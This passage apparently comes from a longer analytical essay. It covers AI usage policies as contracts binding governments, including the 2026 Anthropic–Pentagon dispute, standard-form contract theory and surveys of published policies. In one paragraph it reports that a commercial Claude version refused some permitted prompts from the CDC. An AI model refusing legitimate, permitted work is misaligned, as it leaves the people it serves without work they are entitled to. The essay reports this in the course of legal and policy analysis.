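# AI Companies' Usage Policies as Contracts That Limit Government Use of Frontier Models

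## Usage policies, standard form contracts and government buyers

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, sets out what an AI company's customers may and may not do with its models. When a government buys access to a model, the published policy or a negotiated version of it becomes part of the contract, so a commercial document limits what soldiers and intelligence officers may do. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) quarreled publicly over whether such a document can bind a state. Chatham House's expert comment *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argued that companies and officials are settling the most consequential limits on AI in contract negotiations because the international agreements on the subject are not binding.

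### What a government is buying

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Most are large language models, which developers train on vast quantities of text to answer questions, write software or summarise documents. With access to tools such as a browser or a database, a model can also carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both sides in one of the 2026 lawsuits accepted that these models sometimes give responses their developers did not intend, and that the risk grows when a model acts on its own.

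A company that sells a missile knows roughly what the buyer will do with it, but AI models are general-purpose. A model that summarises invoices can also summarise intercepted messages without modification, so a seller who wants to exclude the second use has to prohibit it in the contract or build something that blocks it.

### Five routes to a model

The simplest way to use a company's model is through the company's own app, website, or API (the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts to the model and receives answers). When customers use these services, the company can usually monitor their use and cut them off.

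A government cloud is a section of a commercial provider's data centres that meets government security standards. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced in 2024 that two Claude models were available in Amazon's government cloud, AWS GovCloud, and in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks at "impact levels" 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers secret data, while Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the AI developers Google, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the cloud providers Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

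The government often uses a model through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own system. Claude first ran on classified networks inside Maven, a toolkit from the contractor Palantir. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), named Maven among several platforms through which its staff use commercial models. The AI company may have its contract with Palantir, and Palantir with the Pentagon, in which case the officer using the model has no agreement with the AI company.

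Finally, some companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and run the model on their own machines. The weights may come with a licence, but the company has no technical means of monitoring or stopping the model's use. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, described open source suppliers as a new effort for the department when he discussed the May agreements.

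These routes overlap, and who runs the computers matters more than what a route is called. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once the company has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic can offer a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it in operations. In practice, this leaves Anthropic closer to a company that has given its weights away than to one that runs an online service.

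### From published policy to binding term

A software licence is a familiar example of how such rules become binding. A student installing a photo editor clicks "I agree" to terms that the publisher's lawyers wrote for every customer, which might forbid her to copy or resell the program. This is a standard form contract, in which one party writes the terms in advance for many customers. Since she can only accept the terms or do without the program, it is also a contract of adhesion. A university that wants ten thousand copies may start from the same form, but its lawyers may get a clause removed. The contract is then no longer one of adhesion, even if most of the form remains.

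Licences belong to private law, the rules that bind parties because of dealings between them. If the student breaks the licence, the publisher can end it or sue her, but her flatmate, who agreed to nothing, owes the publisher nothing under it. Public law does not depend on such dealings. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, binds the government whether or not it has signed anything. If an agency breaches a company's usage policy by watching someone, the company ordinarily has a claim under the contract, but the person watched does not, because that person is not a party to it.

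A published policy usually becomes a contract term through incorporation by reference, a sentence in the main contract that makes a separate document part of it. Terms that Anthropic has used for individual customers treat access to the service as agreement and include the acceptable use policy. For businesses that used Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) incorporated the policy by reference and allowed Anthropic to update it. Those businesses also had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users complied, so the policy's rules can apply through a chain of contracts to people who never read them.

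Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are modified for federal agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft on the General Services Administration (GSA) purchasing schedule. Each order is subject to the usage policy in force on the order's start date. Later updates generally don't apply during that order unless the agency buys more services or a change in the law requires the update. If the agency thinks an update materially changes the bargain, the two sides negotiate. Even an agency that accepts the standard form therefore has some protection against new rules partway through an order, which the earlier Google cloud wording did not offer on its face.

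Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including customers of cloud providers and resellers. But it allows Anthropic to agree to different restrictions with certain governmental customers if it judges those restrictions and the accompanying safeguards adequate. These terms are from a version dated 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026).

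### Why a state is an unusual customer

The textbook customer under a standard form is small, replaceable and subject to laws that somebody else made. A state is none of these.

Unlike a student using a photo editor, the government can change the laws that limit how it uses a product. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. That is a real limit, but the government helps decide where it lies. Congress can amend a surveillance statute, and the Pentagon can revise its own directives, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

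Governments also keep secrets from their suppliers and the public. Two months after the May agreements, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, that the only term the Pentagon had disclosed was permission for "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full text and asked whether all eight companies had signed the same language. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a clause firmly restricts the government or only restates existing law.

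In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million each, and it described a partnership with GSA to use the buying power of the whole government. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its employees used AI tools within five months, a figure that Warren quotes. A buyer of this size can ask for its own terms, but it does not always do so. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that an agency buying a commercial product on commercial terms starts from the seller's standard conditions, including its usage policy. For the 2025 awards, the CDAO instead used other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules and contain whatever terms the parties negotiate.

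The largest difference between government and private buyers is probably the state's power to punish. A dissatisfied business can take its money elsewhere, but the US government can also issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which excludes the supplier from specified government contracts. At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with this designation and raised the Defense Production Act, which he said might compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. However, constitutional rules on free speech and fair procedure restrain a state that punishes a supplier more than they restrain a private buyer, and Anthropic based its lawsuits partly on these rules.

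### Policy, contract and technical safeguards

Much of the argument over military AI confuses the published policy, the negotiated government contract and the technical safeguards, which can differ widely. For example, suppose a defence agency has bought a commercial dataset of phone locations, an analyst wants a model to trace the movements of several thousand Americans in it, and the agency's lawyers consider this legal.

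Anthropic's published policy forbids tracking people's physical location without their consent, including by analyzing previously collected data. This is a fixed prohibition, a term that bars a use even where the law would allow it, so a lawyer's opinion that the tracking is legal makes no difference. The prohibition applies to a government analyst only if the agency's contract incorporates the public policy unchanged.

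The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. That prohibition would presumably cover tracing several thousand people but might not cover tracing one suspect, although the public usage policy forbids both.

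Under OpenAI's contract, the answer depends on wording that changed within days. The passage OpenAI published on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing legal authorities. This is a limit by reference, meaning that it bars a use only as far as named laws or government policies do. If the tracking is legal, OpenAI has little basis to object. On 2 March the company announced additional language that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data, which almost exactly describes the analyst's plan. The new language also opens with a reference to applicable laws, and it is debatable how much that weakens the prohibition.

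These terms do not physically stop the analyst from using the model, but technical safeguards might. Such safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (separate programs that score prompts or answers for signs of misuse), access controls, and the choice of where the model runs. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". So unless the model refused, the tracing would go ahead, and Anthropic would probably never learn of it.

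OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which it runs the model in the cloud, involves staff with security clearances, and keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, including classifiers that it can update. The company believes this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. Outsiders cannot inspect the system to check OpenAI's account.

Safeguards can also block what a contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Tillipman sees the same difficulty in OpenAI's agreement, which permits all lawful purposes but, by OpenAI's account, leaves the safety stack to OpenAI's discretion. She notes in Washington Technology that the published text does not settle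 which provision controls if the stack blocks a lawful use.

### The 2026 dispute and the questions it raises

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled the government's measures unlawful, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing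 on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

The theory of standard form contracts was developed around companies that impose terms on weak customers. Whether it predicts anything useful when the customer is a government depends partly on what the published policies forbid governments to do and how freely companies can rewrite them. It also depends on whose terms prevail under purchasing law when an agency and a company each propose their own, and what the company can do about a breach. Even a favourable contract may exclude nothing that the law does not already exclude, and the company may be unable to detect a forbidden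 use on a network it cannot see. The events of 2026 raise further questions about power: why other companies signed what Anthropic refused, how far a government may go in punishing a supplier for its terms, and whether governments outside the United States bargain differently. The companies and the Pentagon also disagree in principle on the prior question of whether a private company's terms should limit an elected government at all.

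## What contract theory predicts when one side writes the terms

Legal scholars have debated standard form contracts since at least the 1940s, mostly with consumers in mind. Helveston and Jacobs (2014) observe that law students learn early to treat unequal bargaining power as a precondition for a contract of adhesion, and that the more powerful party is usually a corporation. When the Pentagon buys access to Claude, Anthropic may still write the first draft of the contract, but the Pentagon has the world's largest military budget.

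A customer may accept bad terms because they don't know about them, a problem that good advice solves, or because they know about them but have nowhere else to go. In 1986 the English contract scholar Hugh Beale illustrated the second case with a captain whose ship is drifting onto rocks. A rescuer could charge him almost anything, however many eminent judges were aboard to advise him. A government has plenty of lawyers, so if it is ever the weaker party, the more likely reason is that it lacks alternatives.

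### Forms as private legislation

Friedrich Kessler, a German scholar who had emigrated to the United States, set out the classic complaint about standard contracts in his 1943 article *Contracts of Adhesion*. He accepted that these contracts reduce costs and that society benefits if firms pass on the savings, but he thought customers who need the goods often cannot shop around, because the firm has a monopoly or all its competitors use the same clauses. The firm can then make rules for its customers much as a legislature makes them for citizens. *Demos vs. Ethnos in Private Law* (Joerges, 1995) quotes Kessler's warning that industrial overlords could impose "a new feudal order of their own making upon a host of vassals". Kessler was worried about authoritarian politics as well as poor warranties, and Joerges traces this alarm to German history. German governments had tolerated uncompetitive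 industries since the depression of 1873, the courts had legalised cartels, and attempts at reform under the Weimar Republic ended when the Nazis took power.

A defence ministry is unlikely to be the weaker party to a contract, but Kessler's point about shopping around still applies to it. Michael Trebilcock, who wrote on the economics of contract law, argued in 1980 that a take-it-or-leave-it offer proves little about market power, which depends on whether a customer who refuses can find competing suppliers. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with four AI developers for its classified networks, so by this test no single developer could dictate terms to it.

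David Slawson took the comparison with legislation further in 1971. He estimated that 99 percent of contracts were forms, according to *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability* (Korobkin, 2003), and objected that most lacked the parties' democratic consent. Voters can remove a legislature whose rules they dislike, but customers have no vote over the lawyers who write a company's terms. Courts still generally enforce those terms against people who have never read them.

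Margaret Jane Radin gave this argument its best-known recent form in *Boilerplate: A Threat to the Rule of Law?* (2013). She concentrates on fine print that removes legal remedies, such as clauses that excuse a firm from liability or force customers into private arbitration. She argues that the state owes the public a working system of remedies and should not let firms waive it on everyone's behalf. In a chapter title, she calls the outcome "democratic degradation", in which the "law" of the firm replaces the law of the state.

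Radin's argument can support either side in the dispute over military AI. A usage policy that forbids mass surveillance takes no remedy away from the public, and may protect people where legislation does not. But a firm wrote the policy and no legislature approved it, so a Pentagon official could use her phrase against it almost unchanged.

Korobkin responds to scholars who object that customers never agreed to the fine print. He argues that if courts threw it out, the parties would not negotiate every clause, because modern transactions are too complicated. The law would instead fill the gaps with default terms that the customer had not agreed to either. In *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, a review of Radin's book, Omri Ben-Shahar also defends standard forms, but he praises Radin for stating openly that fine print involves no real consent.

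### What a customer agrees to without reading

Karl Llewellyn, in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), tried to explain how a form could bind people who hadn't read it. On his account, customers who sign a form agree specifically to the general type of deal and to the few terms they "dickered" (haggled) over, such as the price. They also give "blanket assent" to any other term that is not unreasonable. But unread fine print "has no business to cut under" the reasonable meaning of the haggled terms, as Llewellyn put it in a passage quoted in Whitford's *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts* (1995).

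Hillman and Rachlinski (2002) thought courts could apply the same approach to online contracts, together with two existing doctrines. The first, unconscionability, lets a court refuse to enforce a shockingly one-sided term if the customer also had no meaningful chance to understand or refuse it. The second, reasonable expectations, lets a court replace an obscure clause with what an ordinary customer would have expected.

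Todd Rakoff's 1983 essay *Contracts of Adhesion* separates the terms that customers bargain over or compare from the "invisible" terms that they do not. It argues that courts should reverse the usual presumption and treat invisible terms as unenforceable unless the firm can justify them. Rakoff also explained that firms like forms because they stabilise dealings with outsiders and suit an organisation with a hierarchy and separate departments, where salespeople presumably should not rewrite the legal department's terms.

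Judges have been more willing than scholars to enforce forms. Whitford describes an academic consensus that assent to a form does not by itself justify enforcing it, but complains that courts too often enforce forms because the consumer "agreed". In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one of the best-known American cases, a company sold a database of telephone listings with a licence that barred commercial use of the cheaper consumer version. A buyer put the data online commercially and argued that he could not have agreed to terms hidden inside the box, but the appeals court enforced the restriction on use. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that terms of use are as much a part of a product as its size or speed, and that competition between sellers protects consumers better than judges can. Ghosh (2015) describes online customers as hurried and short of attention, which makes them unlikely to compare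 sellers' terms as Easterbrook's reasoning requires.

On any of these accounts, if the Pentagon signed the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop, they would be about as binding as contract terms can be, because both sides' lawyers had read them and argued over them for months. The dozens of other rules in a published usage policy that a contract incorporates by reference are less clearly binding. If nobody discussed those rules, the parties gave them only blanket assent, and Llewellyn would not let them undercut a permission the parties had negotiated.

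### Why unread terms get worse

Easterbrook's argument about competition assumes that customers notice the terms. Korobkin argues that people compare only a few features of a product, which he calls salient, and ignore the rest. Sellers have to compete on the salient features, and price is nearly always one of them. They can save money on the other features without losing customers. Competition can therefore make the fine print worse, because a seller who spends money on terms that customers ignore has to charge more and may lose sales.

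Suppose several companies sell similar AI subscriptions that cost 100 per customer to provide. Each company could promise not to train its models on customers' files. Keeping that promise would cost the company 3 per customer, and each customer would value the privacy at 10.

If everyone reads the terms and competition keeps prices close to costs, the subscription sells for 103 with the promise and 100 without it. Customers pay the extra 3 because the promise is worth 10 to them, so a company that drops it loses its business. If nobody reads the terms, the two subscriptions look identical apart from the price. Customers choose the cheaper one, so every company has to drop the promise. Each customer saves 3 and loses 10, which leaves them 7 worse off. The companies gain nothing lasting, because competition forces them to pass their savings on through lower prices.

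The economists' traditional answer is that not everyone needs to read. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that an informed minority can protect everybody else, as long as sellers cannot tell readers from non-readers and offer them different terms. To see how large this minority must be, suppose that competition is weaker and a company earns a profit of 20 on each of its 1,000 customers while keeping the promise. If it drops the promise without changing its price, it earns 23 per customer but loses everyone who reads the terms:

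- Profit from keeping the promise: 20 × 1,000 = 20,000
- Profit from dropping it: 23 × (1,000 − readers)

Dropping the promise is more profitable if there are 130 readers or fewer. In general, keeping it is more profitable only if readers make up more than *s* / (*m* + *s*) of the customers, where *s* is the saving per customer from dropping the promise and *m* is the original profit per customer. Here the threshold is 3/23, or about 13 percent.

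### How many people read

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether such a minority exists. They tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read no more than a small part.

Bakos and colleagues tracked people's browsing instead of surveying them, because people exaggerate how much they read. An earlier version of the study (2009) used data on every page that 45,091 households visited over a month and how long they stayed on each. It separated potential buyers from people who had come for other reasons, such as finding a manual, and counted anyone who kept a licence open for at least one second as having looked at it. Shoppers were somewhat more likely to look at the licences of small companies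 and of suspicious-looking products such as free software. This suggests that people choose fairly sensibly which licences to look at, even if they give them very little attention overall.

With two readers per 1,000, the company in the example earns 22,954 by dropping its promise and 20,000 by keeping it. Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for a real term, maintenance and support. They estimated that sellers would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer it, and that this would probably be true even with ten or a hundred times as many readers.

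Other estimates of readership are higher. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) cites estimates of the share of people who open terms or privacy policies, ranging from less than 1 percent to roughly 20 percent. The highest figure would be enough to preserve the promise in the example, but only if everyone who opened the document read and understood it.

Unread terms are not always terrible. Slawson called imposed terms "almost universally unfair", but Marotta-Wurgler's analysis of 647 software licences found that, while almost all were more restrictive than the rules the law would otherwise supply, they did not all sink to the legal minimum. Something, perhaps concern for reputation, seems to restrain sellers even when buyers don't read the terms. The browsing data also come from households shopping for software, so they are weak evidence about a government department with its own contracting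 officers.

### When one large buyer reads

The thousand customers could instead be one agency that buys 1,000 subscriptions and has lawyers who read the contract. The promise is worth 10,000 to the agency and costs the company 3,000. If the company strikes it out, the agency can offer 5,000 to have it back, which leaves both sides better off. It can also threaten to take its business elsewhere, which would cost the company far more than the 3,000 it hoped to save. Bargaining power mostly affects the price. A powerful agency may pay nothing extra and a weak one may pay almost 10,000, but the promise stays in the contract either way.

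This helps a buyer that wants protection from a seller, but the usage restrictions in the military AI dispute protect other people from the buyer. Suppose that a ban on tracking Americans deprives an agency of intelligence it values at 10, and that the company values the ban at 3 because it helps the company's reputation. The same bargaining now removes the ban, since the agency can pay the company more than 3 to give it up. This happens even if the people the agency would track stand to lose 50, because they are not part of the negotiation. Korobkin argues for trusting the market with terms that buyers notice, but he explicitly excludes significant harms to third parties, which are the main issue for a privacy restriction on a government.

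The ban could still stay in the contract if it were worth more than 10 to the company. Its staff might threaten to resign, its other customers might object, or its leaders might refuse to sell a model for that purpose. Standard economic models can include such preferences but do not explain where they come from.

A company's right to change its terms complicates the example, because even a customer who reads the terms carefully may later face different ones. Suppose the company keeps its promise until customers have built their work around the product and switching to a competitor would cost each of them 12. If it then drops the promise, each customer loses 10 but stays, because switching would cost more. A large buyer can foresee this and demand fixed terms, as federal agencies partly do when they buy Claude through Carahsoft.

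### Harsh terms and lenient enforcement

Sellers often treat customers better than their contracts require. Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner argued in 2006 that this can make one-sided terms reasonable even when customers are well informed. A seller usually has a reputation to protect, while an individual customer does not. If the contract gave customers generous rights, some would abuse them in ways that are hard to prove in court. So the seller writes a strict term, waives it for honest customers and enforces it against the rest. A hotel might charge for late cancellations but waive the fee for a guest whose flight was grounded. Jason Johnston emphasised in the same year that firms let employees make exceptions, so the standard contract becomes a starting point for negotiation with customers who complain.

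Bakos and colleagues mention lenient enforcement as one possible substitute for an informed minority, though they could not test this with their browsing data. The idea fits commercial usage policies fairly well. A company cannot list every harmful request in advance, so it may forbid a broad category and then overlook the harmless cases. Anthropic's policy also allows exceptions for certain governments.

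Bebchuk and Posner's argument fits a classified deployment much less well. A company can enforce a term selectively only if it knows what its customers are doing, and Anthropic cannot see prompts on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon also buys repeatedly and has its own reputation among suppliers, which weakens their reason for giving all the discretion to the seller. A military planner may find little comfort in a supplier's record of leniency, because the supplier could decide to enforce the term during an operation.

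### Unclear terms and forms that the government writes

Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*, which encourages drafters to be clear. Suppose a company's form forbids "mass surveillance" without defining it, and an agency tracks the phones of 300 people. If "mass" could reasonably be read to include or exclude tracking 300 people, the rule favours the agency's narrower reading. It would favour the company if the agency had written an unclear permission. Courts generally use the rule only when other evidence of what the parties meant does not settle the question. The rule also has little force when both sides' lawyers worked on the wording, so it is less relevant to the most heavily negotiated Pentagon agreements.

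The US government writes many standard clauses of its own, and courts have sometimes treated its contractors as the weaker party. In *United States v. Seckinger* (1970), the government wanted a plumbing contractor to reimburse it for compensation paid to an injured worker, even though the government's own negligence had contributed to the accident. It relied on a standard clause that made the contractor responsible for damage caused by the contractor's fault. The Supreme Court read the clause against the government as its drafter, noted the "vast disparity in bargaining power" between the United States and its contractors, and held the contractor responsible only for its own share of the fault.

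But courts can still enforce a contract of adhesion when a public body writes it. In *Rudbart v. North Jersey District Water Supply Commission* (1992), which Korobkin cites to define the term, a New Jersey water authority had sold notes to investors on terms that let it redeem the notes early by announcing this in newspapers. Investors who missed the announcement lost interest on their notes. New Jersey's highest court agreed that these were contracts of adhesion but enforced them. Among other factors, it considered how much economic pressure the investors had been under to accept the terms.

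An AI company that signed the Pentagon's form would probably struggle to prove that kind of pressure if it stood to lose only the sale. It would have a better argument if the government had threatened to punish it for refusing.

### Four predictions

Applied to AI companies and governments, the theory suggests the following:

1. A government that reads the terms and can turn to other suppliers will negotiate away restrictions that cost it more than they are worth to the company. Customers without this leverage will get the published policy.
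2. A restriction that mainly protects outsiders will survive if the company values it highly for its own reasons, or if the government gives up little by accepting it.
3. Where a company cannot monitor use, a restriction will hold only as far as the government chooses to comply. Companies that care about their restrictions will therefore try to keep technical control.
4. Companies will reserve the right to change terms for small customers, but will give up some or all of that right for large ones.

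### Where a state differs from a consumer

These predictions treat the government as a very large customer, which leaves out some of its powers. In the example, the worst thing the agency could do was leave. A state can also threaten a supplier's business with others, as Hegseth did when he raised the possibility of a supply chain risk designation. A company facing that threat could lose much more than the sale, so it might give up a term it would have kept in an ordinary negotiation. Whether the threat works depends partly on whether courts allow the government to carry it out.

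Consumer theory also assumes that a term's meaning stays roughly fixed after both sides sign. The government can widen an "any lawful use" clause by changing the law, so a company might understand every word when it signs and still not know what the clause will permit two years later.

Secrecy causes a different problem, because an informed minority can discipline sellers only if it can read the terms, and a company's reputation suffers only if people find out what it agreed to. Hoffman notes in *Defeating the Empire of Forms* that commentators on form contracts have tended to focus on things like font, length and readability. Improving these doesn't help if the contract is secret, and most of the text of the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements was still secret when Senator Warren asked for it.

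Macneil (1984) distinguishes individual consent from collective consent as grounds for binding people to rules. Most of the literature on form contracts is about whether an individual customer really consented. An agency that signs a contract has certainly consented, and it can claim to act with the collective consent of the public. But the people it might watch have not individually agreed to the contract, and they may be foreigners with no part in the collective decision either.

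Finally, a government department's contracting officers may study every clause of a contract that the analyst typing the prompts has never seen. She is in the same position as a household that buys software without reading the licence, unless somebody turns the usage policy into training, internal orders or a warning on her screen.

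## What the published policies say about governments, and how companies change them

The public version of Anthropic's usage policy rarely mentions governments, but it forbids much of what armies, police forces and intelligence agencies do. Anthropic bars customers from designing weapons, mounting them on drones, or building or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The surveillance rules forbid several kinds of tracking, including "battlefield management" and predictive policing. One of the few clauses that name governments prohibits identifying content for them to censor.

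The rules on policing bar customers from using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" about whom to investigate, charge, detain or prosecute. A detective who asks Claude which of five suspects to investigate first would therefore break the policy, even if she makes the final choice herself. She could still use Claude for legal research, which the policy expressly permits.

Civilian agencies may use Claude more freely. It can help them decide asylum claims or welfare applications, provided that a qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation reviews it and the applicant learns that AI was involved. Where the law allows, an agency can skip the review before granting a benefit in full, but not before refusing or reducing it.

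Anthropic's public policy does not explicitly state the two restrictions that the company refused to drop in 2026. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans "by its terms". This is easy to accept for surveillance, since a ban on tracking anyone without consent also covers mass tracking. It is less obvious for warfare, because the complaint's summary of the policy mentions designing weapons and delivery processes, and an army can use a weapon that somebody else designed. The November 2026 text supports the argument better because it also covers operating weapons.

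### The other five companies

OpenAI reserves the right to approve some uses that Anthropic's public policy bans. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as they stood on 3 October 2025, prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". According to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*, the version dated 29 October 2025 kept this requirement and also banned weapons development, social scoring, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their personal traits. Because of the word "solely", a police force could presumably still make such predictions if it combined those traits with an arrest record.

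The approval requirement obliges an intelligence agency to ask OpenAI for permission, but doesn't specify what OpenAI will approve. This makes it different from both a fixed prohibition and a limit by reference. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power, but argues that democracies need such tools to defend themselves. These principles explain why OpenAI might approve or refuse a request, but don't commit it to either.

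Google's policy was much less specific about military work. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that the policy prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent" but did not explicitly restrict weapons. In December 2024 Google revised the policy to make clear that customers could automate decisions in high-risk areas such as employment with human supervision.

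By April 2025, Meta had spent five months inviting the US military to use Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Yet its acceptable use policy for Llama 4, from that month, still barred uses related to the military, warfare and espionage, which made Meta's rules look like the strictest of all on war.

xAI and Microsoft have each released models without any acceptable use policy. Klyman lists xAI's Grok-1 and Microsoft's Phi-2 among them, both under standard software licences that leave users free to do what they like. The usage policy that xAI adopted in January 2025 singled out biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and in May 2024 it changed the code of conduct for that service to bar facial recognition by or for American police departments.

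So Anthropic's and Meta's public rules would have banned an air force from using their models to help choose targets. OpenAI's would have called for approval, and the version of Google's policy that Klyman examined had no explicit rule on weapons. But an air force is the kind of customer most likely to get terms that differ from the public rules.

### Exceptions for selected agencies

Since at least June 2024, Anthropic's usage policy has included the clause that allows separate rules for governments. An agency can't demand an exception under this clause, and nobody outside the company can challenge one.

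The exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024 were narrow. They let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to detect human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or to warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons remained. The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in the company's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangers.

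By January 2026 the Pentagon's exceptions had grown to include the intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described. Anthropic might say that the 2024 ban never applied to operations authorised by a state because they are not "malicious", but an ordinary reader of the 2024 announcement would probably not have guessed this.

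The rules on weapons seem to have loosened as well. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model for "target identification" during the bombing of Iran. Anthropic's public usage policy now forbids software for targeting, but Central Command's terms came from the Pentagon's version, so the reported use doesn't show that it broke any rule. Anthropic said in court that those terms recognise the government's "unique needs and capabilities".

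Domestic law enforcement agencies got less favorable terms. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement found the surveillance rules a problem. The exceptions published in 2024 covered foreign intelligence, so they would not have helped these agencies much. This roughly matches the prediction that customers with less leverage get the published policy, although the FBI is not a small customer. Anthropic may instead have been more concerned about surveillance inside the United States than abroad.

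### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman's survey is the most systematic account of these policies before the Pentagon's negotiations began. He searched the terms of service of each developer on a list of foundation model developers for restrictions on use. If he found none, he checked the licence for the developer's main model, and then any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. He found 30 policies as of April 2024, from 19 American developers and 11 others.

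He then went through every policy line by line and recorded each distinct use it prohibited, which gave him 127 categories. On a second pass, he marked which categories each policy contained, counting a match only if the wording was nearly identical. Anthropic's policy had the most, with 69, followed by OpenAI's and Cohere's with 46 each. Meta's had 44, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six.

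The most common bans were on misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies. Only seven policies explicitly restricted weapons: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Stability AI and the research institute AI2. Seven restricted surveillance, and AI2's was unusual in naming "military surveillance". Klyman suggests that developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability, since more of them banned misinformation than child sexual abuse material.

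These counts show how often companies mentioned a subject, but a policy that never mentions weapons may still restrict them through a general ban on violence. Strict matching of wording also gives higher counts to long policies that list many variations. A one-line ban on all military use would count as a single category, although it would exclude more Pentagon business than twenty narrow bans.

All 30 policies prohibited breaking the law. Klyman points out that this makes a policy flexible, because what it prohibits changes with the law. It also means that the policy adds few restrictions on a government customer beyond those already in law. Developers without specific rules on weapons or surveillance were therefore fairly close to offering an "any lawful use" clause in 2024, before the Pentagon had demanded one.

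The survey could not establish what terms governments had agreed to. Klyman warned that developers might negotiate private contracts with weapons manufacturers, and that cloud companies might obtain altered terms when they resold a model. Commercial customers can also privately accept restrictions on a model that has no published ones. In either case, the published terms that regulators read differ from the terms the customer follows.

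He also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Later evidence suggests little improvement. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies revealed especially little about how people used their models after release. The researchers changed many of their questions between editions, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test.

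### Policy changes from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's policy used to prohibit "military and warfare" uses outright. In January 2024, the company deleted that line while rewriting the whole document. It described the new version as clearer and did not announce that it was opening its models to armed forces. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later.

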